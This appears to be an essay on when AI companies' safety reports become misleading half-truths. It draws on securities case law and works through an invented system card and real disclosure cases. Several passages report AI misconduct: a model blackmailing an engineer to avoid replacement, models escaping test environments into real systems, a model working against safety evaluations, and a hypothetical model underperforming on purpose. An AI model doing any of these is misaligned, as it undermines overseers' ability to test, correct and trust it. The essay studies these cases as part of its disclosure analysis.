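The European Union's AI Act (2024) explicitly penalizes incomplete information, but only when it is given to officials. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is many times the American maximum. A company that answers the Commission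 fully could still publish only its four good results without breaking this article.

The table compares how each law treats an omission.

| Law | Who receives the information | Omissions that the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors | Those that make a statement misleading |
| Section 11 | Buyers of newly issued securities | The same, plus any material fact that the rules require |
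| EU consumer directive | Consumers | Any material fact needed for an informed decision |
| SB 53 | The public | None by name, but it bans misleading statements and requires large developers to report results |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The public | None by name, but it bans misleading statements |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The European Commission | Anything that leaves the information incomplete |

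These AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. California's ban, the oldest, has been in force for eleven months. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can have broken them as of December 2026. Anyone advising a developer on what "misleading" means therefore still has to reason from cases about streets, dividends and billing codes.

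### What changes when an AI company sells shares to the public

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Rule 10b-5 already applied when the company sold shares privately, but a public offering puts three further kinds of pressure on its statements about safety.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is one law that can make a company liable for silence. Buyers of securities who sue over a registration statement do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The SEC's rules require the statement to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. If a dangerous ability in one of Anthropic's models is such a factor and the statement omits it, the company could be liable even if no sentence is misleading. Section 11 does not cover a system card published separately.

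After the offering, a public company must file annual and quarterly reports, which require the same discussion of risks and, under Item 303, of known trends. The duty to disclose therefore recurs, but Langevoort points out that the next filing may be up to 90 days away. A developer that got an alarming test result just after filing would not have to tell investors at once, unless the result made something it had said in the meantime misleading.

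Class actions under Rule 10b-5 are the third pressure, and they can cover safety statements outside the official filings if investors would rely on them. People who bought shares on an efficient market do not each have to show that they read the misleading statement, because courts presume that they relied on the market price, which the statement distorted. A misleading sentence in a system card might cost $1 million under SB 53, and far more in a class action if the share price fell sharply when the truth came out.

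Some of the case law on these claims fits AI companies closely. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that a failure to prevent improper access to users' data could harm its business. Investors later complained that the report presented improper access as a mere possibility when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. As Langevoort recounts, a federal appeals court sided with the investors, two to one. The dissenting judge thought that no reasonable investor would read a warning about future harm as a promise that nothing had gone wrong so far. The Supreme Court heard arguments but dismissed the case without deciding it, so the investors' victory stands in the western states, including California. An AI company there would be unwise to tell investors that its models "could" be able to break into computer networks if one had already done so in a test.

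A statement of opinion can also be a half-truth. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and allegedly did not mention that its own lawyers had doubts. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that a reasonable investor would need to understand it. A company that says "We believe this model is safe to release" could mislead in the same way if it doesn't mention that its own evaluators objected.

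These rules may matter more than usual at Anthropic, because its public shareholders will have almost no control over the company and so will depend heavily on what its managers tell them. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of the board and that the founders hold just over half of the votes on nearly everything else. But securities law covers only omissions that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy or sell shares, and it compensates only for losses on those shares. If hackers used an AI model's undisclosed ability to break into a hospital's network, the hospital could recover nothing under these rules except losses on any stock it owned in the company.

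## How much must a speaker add?

A company that accepts the duty to complete has to know when its account is complete enough, and a critic might say that no account ever is. Each of the six evaluations has its own prompts, software, number of runs and pages of transcripts, and any of these could matter to someone. Every addition is also a new statement that may need more additions. If the company reveals that its model broke into a practice network, for example, readers will want to know how strong the network's defenses were. So the duty seems either to have no end or to end wherever a judge later decides it should have.

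The duty is only to avoid leaving a false picture. The critic is right that no account is complete, but an incomplete account need not leave a false picture. The seller in Queens had to mention Rutledge Street because listing two planned streets implied that there was no third. The list implied nothing about the drains, so the seller could leave them out. Four questions help to find where the duty ends.

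1. What subject did the speaker raise?
2. Would the omitted fact change a reasonable reader's conclusion on that subject?
3. Is the omitted fact as specific as what the speaker said?
4. Has something since made the statement misleading?

The first three questions are about what the speaker must add at the time, and the fourth is about what he must add later. American judges have dealt with all four, though separately and mostly in lawsuits by investors. They are more lenient on the third than a moral test should be.

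### What subject did the speaker raise?

Langevoort imagines a stranger in a small town who asks a local the way to a restaurant. The local gives accurate directions but doesn't mention that the restaurant is closed. Although he literally spoke only about streets, he presumably knew the stranger wanted a meal, so the subject was how to get a meal at that restaurant. He should therefore have mentioned that it was closed, but he did not have to add that the food is better in the next town.

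Speakers often choose their subject carefully. In another of Langevoort's examples, a chief executive is to address an investor conference just after her company's largest customers have cut their orders because of poor quality. She decides to talk only about a promising new product line and the company's careful management of its cash. She raises the subject of the unhappy customers if she presents these as an account of how the company is doing, but not if she presents them as two pieces of news.

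Judges sometimes define a statement's subject narrowly. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), investors sued over several warnings that did not mention Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them proceed with their claims over the warnings about outsiders improperly obtaining users' data. It dismissed their claims over two other warnings, about security breaches and the public losing faith in Facebook's products, because neither related to what Cambridge Analytica had done.

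The lawyers in *Macquarie*, the fuel oil case, disagreed about how broadly to define a subject. Richard Zelichov (2026), of the law firm Katten, recounts that the company's lawyer wanted to count only omitted facts that resembled the statement in both subject matter and specificity. The investors' lawyer wanted to count any omitted fact on the same subject, broadly defined. If the subject is too broad, a critic can object to any omission, because every fact about a model relates to "the model". A definition that is too narrow would make the third street in Queens a different subject from the first two. A sensible middle course is to ask what question a reader would expect the document to answer. Readers would expect less from a page headed "Results of our biological weapons evaluations" than from one headed "Safety evaluation results", so its author has less to add.

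### Would the fact change a reasonable reader's conclusion?

The leading case on this question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy that brought in about 70% of the company's sales. According to the investors who sued, doctors had been telling Matrixx since 1999 that some patients lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. By September 2003 one doctor had seen ten such patients. Two of the doctors had also told Matrixx about earlier research suggesting that zinc, the active ingredient, could cause the problem.

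Matrixx told investors that its revenue would rise by 50%, and later by 80%. In early 2004 the press reported an official inquiry, and the company replied that the claims about smell were "completely unfounded and misleading". Matrixx had done no research of its own. The share price recovered to $13.40, then fell to $9.94 three days later, when a television program reported the doctor's findings.

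Matrixx argued that a few reports of harm could not matter to investors unless they were statistically significant, which roughly means too numerous to attribute to chance. The Court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned Matrixx in 2009 without citing any statistically significant data. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the importance of such reports depends on their source, content and context.

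She did not require drug companies to disclose every report. The FDA had entered almost 500,000 of them into its system in 2009 alone, and someone falling ill after taking a drug does not show that the drug caused the illness. Earlier judges had worried that managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court therefore kept its existing test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

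The same reasoning applies to safety evaluations, which can be expensive and may consist of only a few runs. If a model breaks into a network in two attempts out of ten, the company can't omit that result just because the sample is small. One strange answer among thousands of transcripts is more like a single complaint from a customer who already had a cold, and the company could probably leave it out.

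The odds used earlier give a rough measure of how much a fact matters. Each worrying result multiplied the reader's odds by five. A result that is equally likely from a dangerous model and a safe one leaves the odds unchanged, so the company can omit it, even if it is embarrassing. This test also stops the critic's chain of additions. The brand of the practice network's cables doesn't matter, but the strength of its defenses does, because breaking into an undefended network is much less alarming.

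Sotomayor also noted that companies can control what they have to disclose under the securities rule by controlling what they say to the market. Matrixx could have declined to comment on the inquiry, but it told investors that the safety of its remedy was well established.

### How much doubt can "we believe" hide?

A sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out evidence against it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful." Investors know that the company might be wrong, but they expect it to have made some serious inquiry and to hold a belief that fits the information it had. If its lawyers had advised that the conduct was illegal, the sentence could mislead even if the managers honestly disagreed with them.

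Kagan thought that a speaker may leave some doubts unmentioned. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague has misgivings, the company may say it believes the practice is lawful and leave out his misgivings, even if he later proves right. People understand that forming an opinion involves weighing competing considerations. They also expect more checking behind a precise opinion. In Kagan's example, a chief executive who believes her warehouse holds 1.3 million televisions seems to have checked more carefully than one who believes she has enough to meet demand.

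Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with only part of this. In his view, people who rely on an expert's opinion assume only that the expert made whatever inquiry the expert considered adequate. This difference matters for AI because nobody has settled how much safety testing is adequate. A developer that sincerely thought one afternoon of testing was enough could say "We believe the model is safe" without misleading anyone by Scalia's standard, but by Kagan's it would mislead readers who reasonably expected more. Kagan's standard fits the definition of a half-truth better, because that definition depends on what readers understand, not on the speaker's state of mind.

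Her standard also has a weakness, because she would judge readers' expectations partly by the customs of the industry, and frontier developers have few settled customs. But a developer can avoid the problem by following her advice to give the basis for an opinion or admit how tentative it is. For example, "We believe the model is safe, after two weeks of testing by six people" lets readers decide whether the testing was enough.

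### Is the omitted fact as specific as what was said?

The third question comes from *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Systems Corporation*, a January 2026 ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Alliance Data was turning its customer rewards business into a separate company, Loyalty Ventures. The business ran a Canadian program called AIR MILES, whose second-largest client was the grocery chain Sobeys. In early 2021 Sobeys said it intended to leave by the end of 2022. It then agreed to delay its earliest exit date by a year in return for a 50% cut in its annual fee.

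That October, Loyalty told investors that it had "deep, long-standing relationships" with several large businesses, including Sobeys, but did not mention the threat to leave or the new terms. Sobeys announced in June 2022 that it was leaving, and Loyalty's shares fell 45% in a day. The company was bankrupt by the following March.

The judges dismissed the investors' suit. They considered the phrase about relationships puffery, cheerful talk that no reasonable investor relies on, and noted that Loyalty had warned that clients might leave. They also held that omitted facts cannot make a statement misleading when the two are at different "levels of generality". The omitted facts must have a "reasonably close fit" with what the company disclosed, and a remark about long-standing relationships implies nothing about the terms of a particular contract. Zelichov welcomes the ruling because he hopes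 it will stop investors from defining a statement's subject so broadly that they can call almost any omission misleading.

A rule like this answers part of the critic's objection, because a company that says it tested its model for dangerous capabilities would not owe readers every transcript. But the rule is too lenient as a moral test. If vagueness excuses omissions, the company that gives the broadest reassurance has to add the least, even though a vague reassurance can mislead people about more things than a precise one. "The model is safe" conflicts with far more possible facts than "The model failed to design a toxin in twenty attempts."

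The Sixth Circuit contrasted Loyalty's case with an earlier one about Bridgestone, the tire maker, in which a statement of confidence in the safety of the company's tires required it to disclose evidence that they were unsafe. So even in that court, a developer that publicly expressed confidence in its model's safety might have to disclose worrying results, though one that wrote only "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" probably would not.

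A better moral rule is that how general a statement is affects how detailed the addition must be, but not whether the speaker owes one. Loyalty could have kept the fee private and still written that Sobeys had been thinking of leaving. A developer that says it is confident in its model's safety should add that two of its six evaluations gave worrying results, but it need not describe them. Some phrases are so empty that readers conclude nothing from them, and these need no addition. "We take safety seriously" is nearly that empty when it stands alone, but when it is printed directly above four good results, it helps persuade readers that the list is complete.

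Judges have a reason to be more lenient than this. A lawsuit can cost a company a great deal even if it wins, and if every hopeful adjective could lead to one, executives would hardly dare describe their own business. Moral criticism burdens a company much less, so it can reasonably apply to more statements. By the moral standard, Loyalty's investors had a fair complaint, because the company named Sobeys as one of its strengths when it knew that Sobeys had threatened to leave and had stayed at half the price.

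### Has something since made the statement misleading?

Rosenblum (1991), in *An Issuer's Duty under Rule 10b-5 to Correct and Update*, distinguishes two duties that may arise after a company has spoken. A duty to correct applies when the company discovers that a statement was misleading from the start, and a duty to update applies when later events make an initially accurate statement misleading.

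His main example of the first duty is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Its manufacturer, A.H. Robins, had indicated in two annual reports and a prospectus that the device was safe and effective. An unpublished research report then concluded that it was less safe and less effective than this. A federal court in New York held that Rule 10b-5 covered the failure to correct the earlier statements, but that investors could sue only under a different provision. An appeals court reversed the second holding and let them sue under Rule 10b-5. Many judges and scholars came to accept a duty to correct.

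The duty to update has been less settled. In a case about Polaroid, the camera maker, three judges first ruled that the company had broken such a duty by not revising a quarterly report. The full court then held that the report had never become misleading, so it did not need to rule on the duty. Rosenblum would limit this duty to forward-looking statements, which are presented as remaining valid after their date. He would not make a company answer for false rumors started by others. When he wrote, the Supreme Court had not ruled on either duty, and he called the whole area murky.

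The Sixth Circuit described a similar duty in *Newtyn*. If new information makes a once-true statement misleading, a company can be liable for keeping quiet about "hard" facts, which are objectively verifiable. It may keep quiet about "soft" ones, such as predictions and opinions, until they are virtually certain. The investors may have missed a better argument. Alliance Data had said in early 2020 that its contract with Sobeys would run until 2024, but the 2021 deal moved the end date up to 2023. That was a hard fact, and it made a specific statement out of date. But the investors had not included the statement in their complaint, so the judges did not consider it.

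A company can also publish a warning about a risk that has already occurred, as Facebook did when it warned about misuse of data after Cambridge Analytica had misused it. According to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit* (2023), the trial court had dismissed the complaints about these warnings because the misconduct was already public knowledge. The Ninth Circuit revived some of these complaints, following an earlier decision about Google's parent company, Alphabet, that allowed investors to sue when a company warned that a risk "could" occur after it had already occurred.

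The Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2025), which supported Facebook in the case, thinks this was wrong, arguing that such warnings are about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. The Sixth Circuit took much the same view in *Newtyn*. Loyalty had warned that losing any of its ten largest clients could reduce its revenue, although three of them had already announced they were leaving. The judges held that a warning about future departures does not imply that none have happened yet. The Justice Department, however, argued that a warning can mislead if it leaves out past occurrences, even when harm to the business is not yet certain. Kocinski (2025) explains in *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures* that the courts remained divided after the Supreme Court dismissed the Facebook case, with the Ninth Circuit as the outlier.

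The Ninth Circuit's view is more convincing as an account of how people understand warnings. Suppose a man sees someone fall through the ice on a frozen lake, then tells other skaters only that the ice could be thin. They will assume that he is being cautious, and some will skate who would have stayed on the bank if he had told them what he saw. The Sixth Circuit had a somewhat easier case because the press had already reported the three departures, so people could learn of them without the speaker's help.

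### An invented system card

Suppose the company with six evaluations publishes the following system card.

> Before release, we tested whether the model had dangerous capabilities and whether it obeyed its safety rules. It gave no useful help with biological or chemical weapons, did not try to copy itself to another computer, and refused harmful requests. Like other advanced models, it could help with a cyberattack. We believe the model is safe to release.

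The company clearly must add both worrying results. The card raises the subject of dangerous capabilities, and the break-in is one. The card also says that the model refused harmful requests, which bears directly on the finding that the model followed its rules less often when nothing suggested a test. Both omitted facts are single test results, like the ones on the card, so they should meet even the Sixth Circuit's standard of fit. Adding only one would not be enough, because on the earlier figures, a reader who saw four clean results and one worrying one would put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 11%, when the right estimate is 37%.

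The sentence about cyberattacks does not make up for the omission. It describes as possible something the model has already done in a test, and it suggests that this model is no different from its competitors. The company can leave out any details of the break-in that would help an attacker.

If the company's scientists think the two evaluations were badly designed, they can say so beside the results. They may omit a result only if the flaw leaves it with no real weight as evidence. For example, if someone had accidentally given the model the network's password, and the model failed to break in when the scientists repeated the test properly, readers would learn nothing from the first run.

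The company should also add that it ran every evaluation with the model's safeguards switched on, because this could change what readers conclude from the published results. Suppose that with safeguards on, a dangerous model gives a worrying result 20% of the time instead of 50%, while a safe one still does so 10% of the time. Each clean result then multiplies the reader's odds that the model is dangerous by 8/9 instead of 5/9. Four clean results lower her estimate from 20% to about 14%, instead of to 2%. The need to add this would be less certain if the company had presented the card as describing only the product customers receive, because readers would then expect the safeguards to be on. But this card describes "the model", and a reader who worries about criminals getting around the safeguards would assume the results covered that danger.

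The internal disagreement is the least clear of the five. If one junior researcher objected to the release and her more experienced colleagues had considered her reasons, the company can say "We believe the model is safe to release" without mentioning her. If the people who ran the cybersecurity tests thought that the model should not be released, the company can't leave that out, because readers would expect its belief to fit the advice of its own experts. Many real disagreements fall between these, and it helps to ask whether the objectors knew more than others about the point in dispute and whether their objection rested on evidence that readers have not seen. Once the company has published all six results, readers can weigh much of that evidence themselves, and the disagreement matters less.

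Staff might argue less freely if the public learned of every objection, but the company does not have to name anyone or publish its internal messages. If the objectors were the cybersecurity testers, the completed card might look like this.

> Before release, we ran six safety evaluations, all with the model's safeguards switched on. The model gave no useful help with biological or chemical weapons, made no attempt to copy itself to another computer, and refused harmful requests. But it broke into a practice computer network with little help, and it followed its safety rules less often when nothing suggested it was being tested. Some of our cybersecurity testers opposed release. We believe the model is safe to release because our filters block requests for help with hacking.

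This adds fewer than thirty words to the original. As the critic predicted, the last sentence raises a new subject, because readers may now wonder how well the filters work. If the company knows that the filters miss one request in five, it must say so too, but it doesn't need to add anything more if they almost never fail.

A month after the model's release, the company's researchers discover that it gives useful help with a biological weapon if someone spreads the request over several conversations. The system card's statement that the model gave no such help in the original tests is still true. But the model has not changed, so the card gave readers a false picture from the first day, although nobody knew it. This makes the case more like the Dalkon Shield than like a change in circumstances, and the company should correct the card. A single odd run is closer to a soft fact, and the researchers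 may take a few days to repeat the test. If the result holds up, they should not wait for the next model's system card to report it. The company clearly has a moral duty to make the correction, but its legal duty is uncertain because few courts have dealt with anything similar.

It is harder to say what the company owes if the model stays the same but the world changes. Suppose another firm releases a tool that makes the model far better at hacking. The system card was accurate when the company published it, so only a duty to update could apply. The company might say that the card describes the model only as of its release date. This is a fair defense of the test results but a weaker one of "safe to release", because the company still releases the model to new customers every day and leaves the card up for them to read. On balance the company should add a dated note, although an open-ended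 duty to update might make some companies reluctant to publish.

Finally, the model failed a test of simple arithmetic. The company can leave this out, because a dangerous model is no more likely than a safe one to get its sums wrong, and the company makes no claim about mathematics in the card. But it could not leave the failure out and also write that the model had passed every test it was given, since that would be false. It would also need to report the failure if the model got the arithmetic wrong only when its instructions mentioned that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. Readers would then have reason to suspect that the model had done badly on purpose and might also have hidden abilities in the tests for biological and chemical weapons.

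## What have AI companies reported, and what have they left out?

The invented company is easy to judge because we know how all six of its evaluations went. Outsiders usually see only what a real company chose to publish. They can tell when a whole report is missing, but seldom whether a published report leaves out a result. A missing report may be innocent silence or a broken promise. To show that a company told a half-truth, a critic has to identify an omitted fact that the company knew or should have known, and that would have changed what readers concluded.

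That kind of proof exists for other industries. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and energy and asbestos companies whose internal research contradicted their public assurances. Outsiders eventually learned what those companies had known. The evidence about AI companies is mostly weaker, and much of it concerns reports that came out late or not at all.

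### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the promises this seemed to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to include Google's safety evaluations and, as far as it could responsibly disclose them, the results on dangerous capabilities. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

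On April 2 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including "assurance evaluations", and that a report was coming. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. About two weeks later Google published a six-page model card. The company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report when the model left its "preview" stage.

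Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations for the lack of detailed results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for a biological weapon. Google might not have finished its safety testing, or it might have finished but decided to withhold the results until the model was available to all users.

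If Google had finished testing and was waiting to publish, the spokesperson's April statement was accurate. The spokesperson had also told readers that more was coming, so Google was making a stated omission, though it may have been breaking its promise. If Google had not finished important tests, the statement was a half-truth, because anyone told that a model was tested before release will assume the important tests are done. Nobody outside Google has shown which explanation is right, or that any of the results were worrying.

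It is easier to establish that Google broke its 2023 promise. Google was offering the preview to the public and promoting it to American college students, which weakens any argument that a preview is not yet a release. People who had relied on the promise had a fair complaint during the weeks without a model card, even if every test had gone well.

OpenAI was more open that April, when it announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its newer reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI was silent about the results, but the explanation was also meant to reassure them, and it does so only partly. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model with a published safety evaluation, so readers could guess that its dangerous abilities fell somewhere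 between those of GPT-4o and o3. They could not guess how well it followed its safety rules, because a model can follow such rules less reliably than both a weaker and a stronger one.

### Does one model's card cover another?

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro. It published some of Pro's scores on capability tests, but its system card covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Mahajan and a co-author (2026) reported that they had found no public safety results for Pro. They thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks, and doubted that OpenAI had tested it internally as thoroughly as Thinking.

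They later corrected part of this. Pro is probably the same underlying model as Thinking, with extra software that has it try a problem several times and picks the best answer. A commenter suggested that OpenAI reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Pro is Thinking with some software on top.
2. The safety checks on Thinking should show that it is safe to release whatever software people put on top of it, including software written by criminals.
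3. So if Thinking is safe to release, Pro is too.

The second step is the doubtful one, because extra attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and the software can recognize a success, it will complete the task 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Tests of Thinking would therefore show what Pro can do only if the testers also gave Thinking repeated attempts. OpenAI has acted on this concern before. It also ran its biological evaluations for GPT-5 on the Pro version, explaining in the system card that it did so partly because Pro's way of working can improve scores and partly because the basic model was already near a danger threshold.

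Mahajan and the co-author had found the difference by accident. They meant to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran them on GPT-5.2 Pro, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed considerably higher scores. OpenAI had not published a separate card for that Pro version either.

The card for Thinking may have misled some readers about Pro. Its title named only Thinking, and OpenAI sold Pro as a separate product, so a careful reader would not assume that the results covered both, but someone who thinks of both as "GPT-5.4" probably would. OpenAI could have prevented this misunderstanding with one sentence explaining whether the results applied to Pro and why. But nobody has pointed to a worrying result that OpenAI knew about and left out, and Mahajan and the co-author thought it very unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's filters. The case is best classed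 as silence about Pro, with some risk that readers would take the Thinking card as an all-clear for Pro.

The same gap is common among AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as shopping or filling in forms. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, summarizes a survey called the AI Agent Index. Researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 leading agents, using public sources and correspondence with the developers up to the end of 2025. Only four agents had their own system cards, and developers had published no internal safety results for 25. The researchers found no public information for about 15% of all entries, and for 64% of the safety entries on agents that browse the web.

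Leon Staufer, who led the survey, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model underneath an agent. Tests of the model alone may not cover the harm an agent can do through the tools and accounts people connect to it. Staufer described the contrast between detailed claims about ability and little evidence about safety as a weak form of "safety washing". This is a fair criticism of what developers choose to talk about, but the survey would give the same blank entry to a developer that had never tested its agent and one that had tested it and hidden the results.

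### Results with the safeguards switched on

McCaslin and colleagues criticize some reports for giving results only with the safeguards switched on. These reports are easier to judge, because the fact readers need is how the company set up the test, and the company certainly knows that. A critic doesn't have to suspect it of hiding a second set of results.

Suppose a model refuses to answer 95 out of 100 questions about making a toxin. The low score could mean that the model can't answer them, or that it can but its safeguards stop it. A company that reports the score as a measure of what the model can do, without mentioning the safeguards, is telling a half-truth, even if it never tested the model without them. It can avoid this by stating that the safeguards were on.

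McCaslin and colleagues therefore propose a standard that would require developers to specify which safeguards were active during each test. Developers would also have to say whether they adapted their methods to get the model's best performance, since a low score can come from testers who did not try very hard. Naming the active safeguards could take half a sentence, so lack of space is a weak reason for leaving them out.

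McCaslin and colleagues discuss the practice in general terms, so it would be unfair to accuse a particular company of it without checking the relevant card. They also list some related tricks that companies have used in ordinary tests of ability, such as trying several versions of a model to get a good score on a particular test, or comparing their own model with competitors' outdated scores. They say these tricks could appear in future safety reports, but do not claim to have found them there.

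### Bad news that companies volunteered

Some companies have published findings that outsiders would probably never have discovered. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another AI model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when, according to the emails, the new model shared its values. Anthropic also explained that it had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

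That explanation is a good example of completing an account so that it doesn't overstate the risk. Without it, readers might have thought that the model blackmailed people in ordinary office work, and was therefore more dangerous than the evidence suggested.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). These announcements were less voluntary than the blackmail report, because the owners of those systems might have noticed and gone public themselves. OpenAI has since had to add to its account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day that autumn to search its records for other unintended activity by its agents,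 and had told the government of New South Wales that the agents had accessed one of the government's websites. An announcement that covers only some of the incidents is not a half-truth if the company didn't know about the others, had taken reasonable care to find them, and reports them as it finds them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI also canceled the launch of a model called Astra around the beginning of October, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Canceling a launch is expensive, which makes the failed tests easier to believe.

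These disclosures show that the companies publish some alarming results, but not that they publish everything. Like the land seller who mentioned only two of the three planned streets, a developer could publish a dramatic result from an artificial scenario and leave out a duller one about something its customers do every day. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did this, but the alarming results they published don't rule it out.

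### Bad news under a reassuring headline

A company can also publish a worrying result but make it easy to overlook. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this complaint about a system card that Anthropic published in 2026. CAISS is the center for AI security and safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to see how open each was and how much of it outsiders could check. They did not test the models.

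The card included tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula explains that this means actively working against attempts to test and evaluate the model's behavior. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling users at risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula's researchers thought it had done so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They called this the clearest sign that Anthropic was presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

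By the definition used here, this is spin and not a half-truth, because the facts were in the card. Carson would probably call it a half-truth, since his definition also covers playing facts down. His view has some force for a long technical document, because many people read only the summary and miss the results that contradict it. A company that publishes the summary separately, as a blog post or press release, should mention the setbacks there too. It should also give the underlying rates, because a sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

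The researchers also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Contamination means that a model has seen test questions during training, which can raise its scores without making it more capable. The omission may mislead people who read the earlier cards, because they might assume there was no problem to report. A company that stops reporting something it regularly disclosed should therefore say so. Still, Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. It would be perverse to criticize a company for disclosing a little less than before while sparing one that had never disclosed anything on the subject.

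According to Simula, Anthropic had also added a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. There may be good security reasons for this. But a user who gets a poor answer may think it is the model's best, and a researcher who tests the public version may underestimate what the model can do.

Simula also found setbacks comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It said that companies across the industry report impressive scores that outsiders can't reproduce, because they depend on private tests or very large computing budgets. Simula's summary doesn't quote a reply from Anthropic.

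### Grades for nine companies

The widest comparison is the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material collected up to June 3 and answers to a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in two of the six areas covered.

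| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

No company scored lower on information sharing than on risk assessment. These grades aren't good evidence that companies are better at reporting their tests than at running them. If a company ran a good evaluation and never mentioned it, the experts would mark down its risk assessment because they wouldn't know about the evaluation.

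The grade for information sharing depends on ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, how it reports serious incidents, what position it takes on proposed laws, whether it took part in the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. So this grade also doesn't measure how complete a company's system cards are. Taking part in the survey and endorsing the statement may be reasonable things to ask of an AI company, but a company could do neither and still publish a full account of every evaluation.

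The Future of Life Institute also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies did business or what they wanted from legislators. An executive who praises regulation while the company lobbies against it may well be misleading people about the company's politics, but we can't infer from that whether a particular safety report left out a bad result.

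Almost every developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, publishes a model card of some kind. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, in January 2026. They found cards for 498 and sections or fields about safety for 376. But the safety sections often contained only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how the model was tested or how it failed. More popular models did not have noticeably better documentation, so user demand does not seem to be enough to improve it.

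Chae and colleagues measured coverage partly by counting safety-related words. Word counts can identify cards that don't discuss a danger, but the invented company's misleading card would have scored well because it mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and safety rules.

### What employees say

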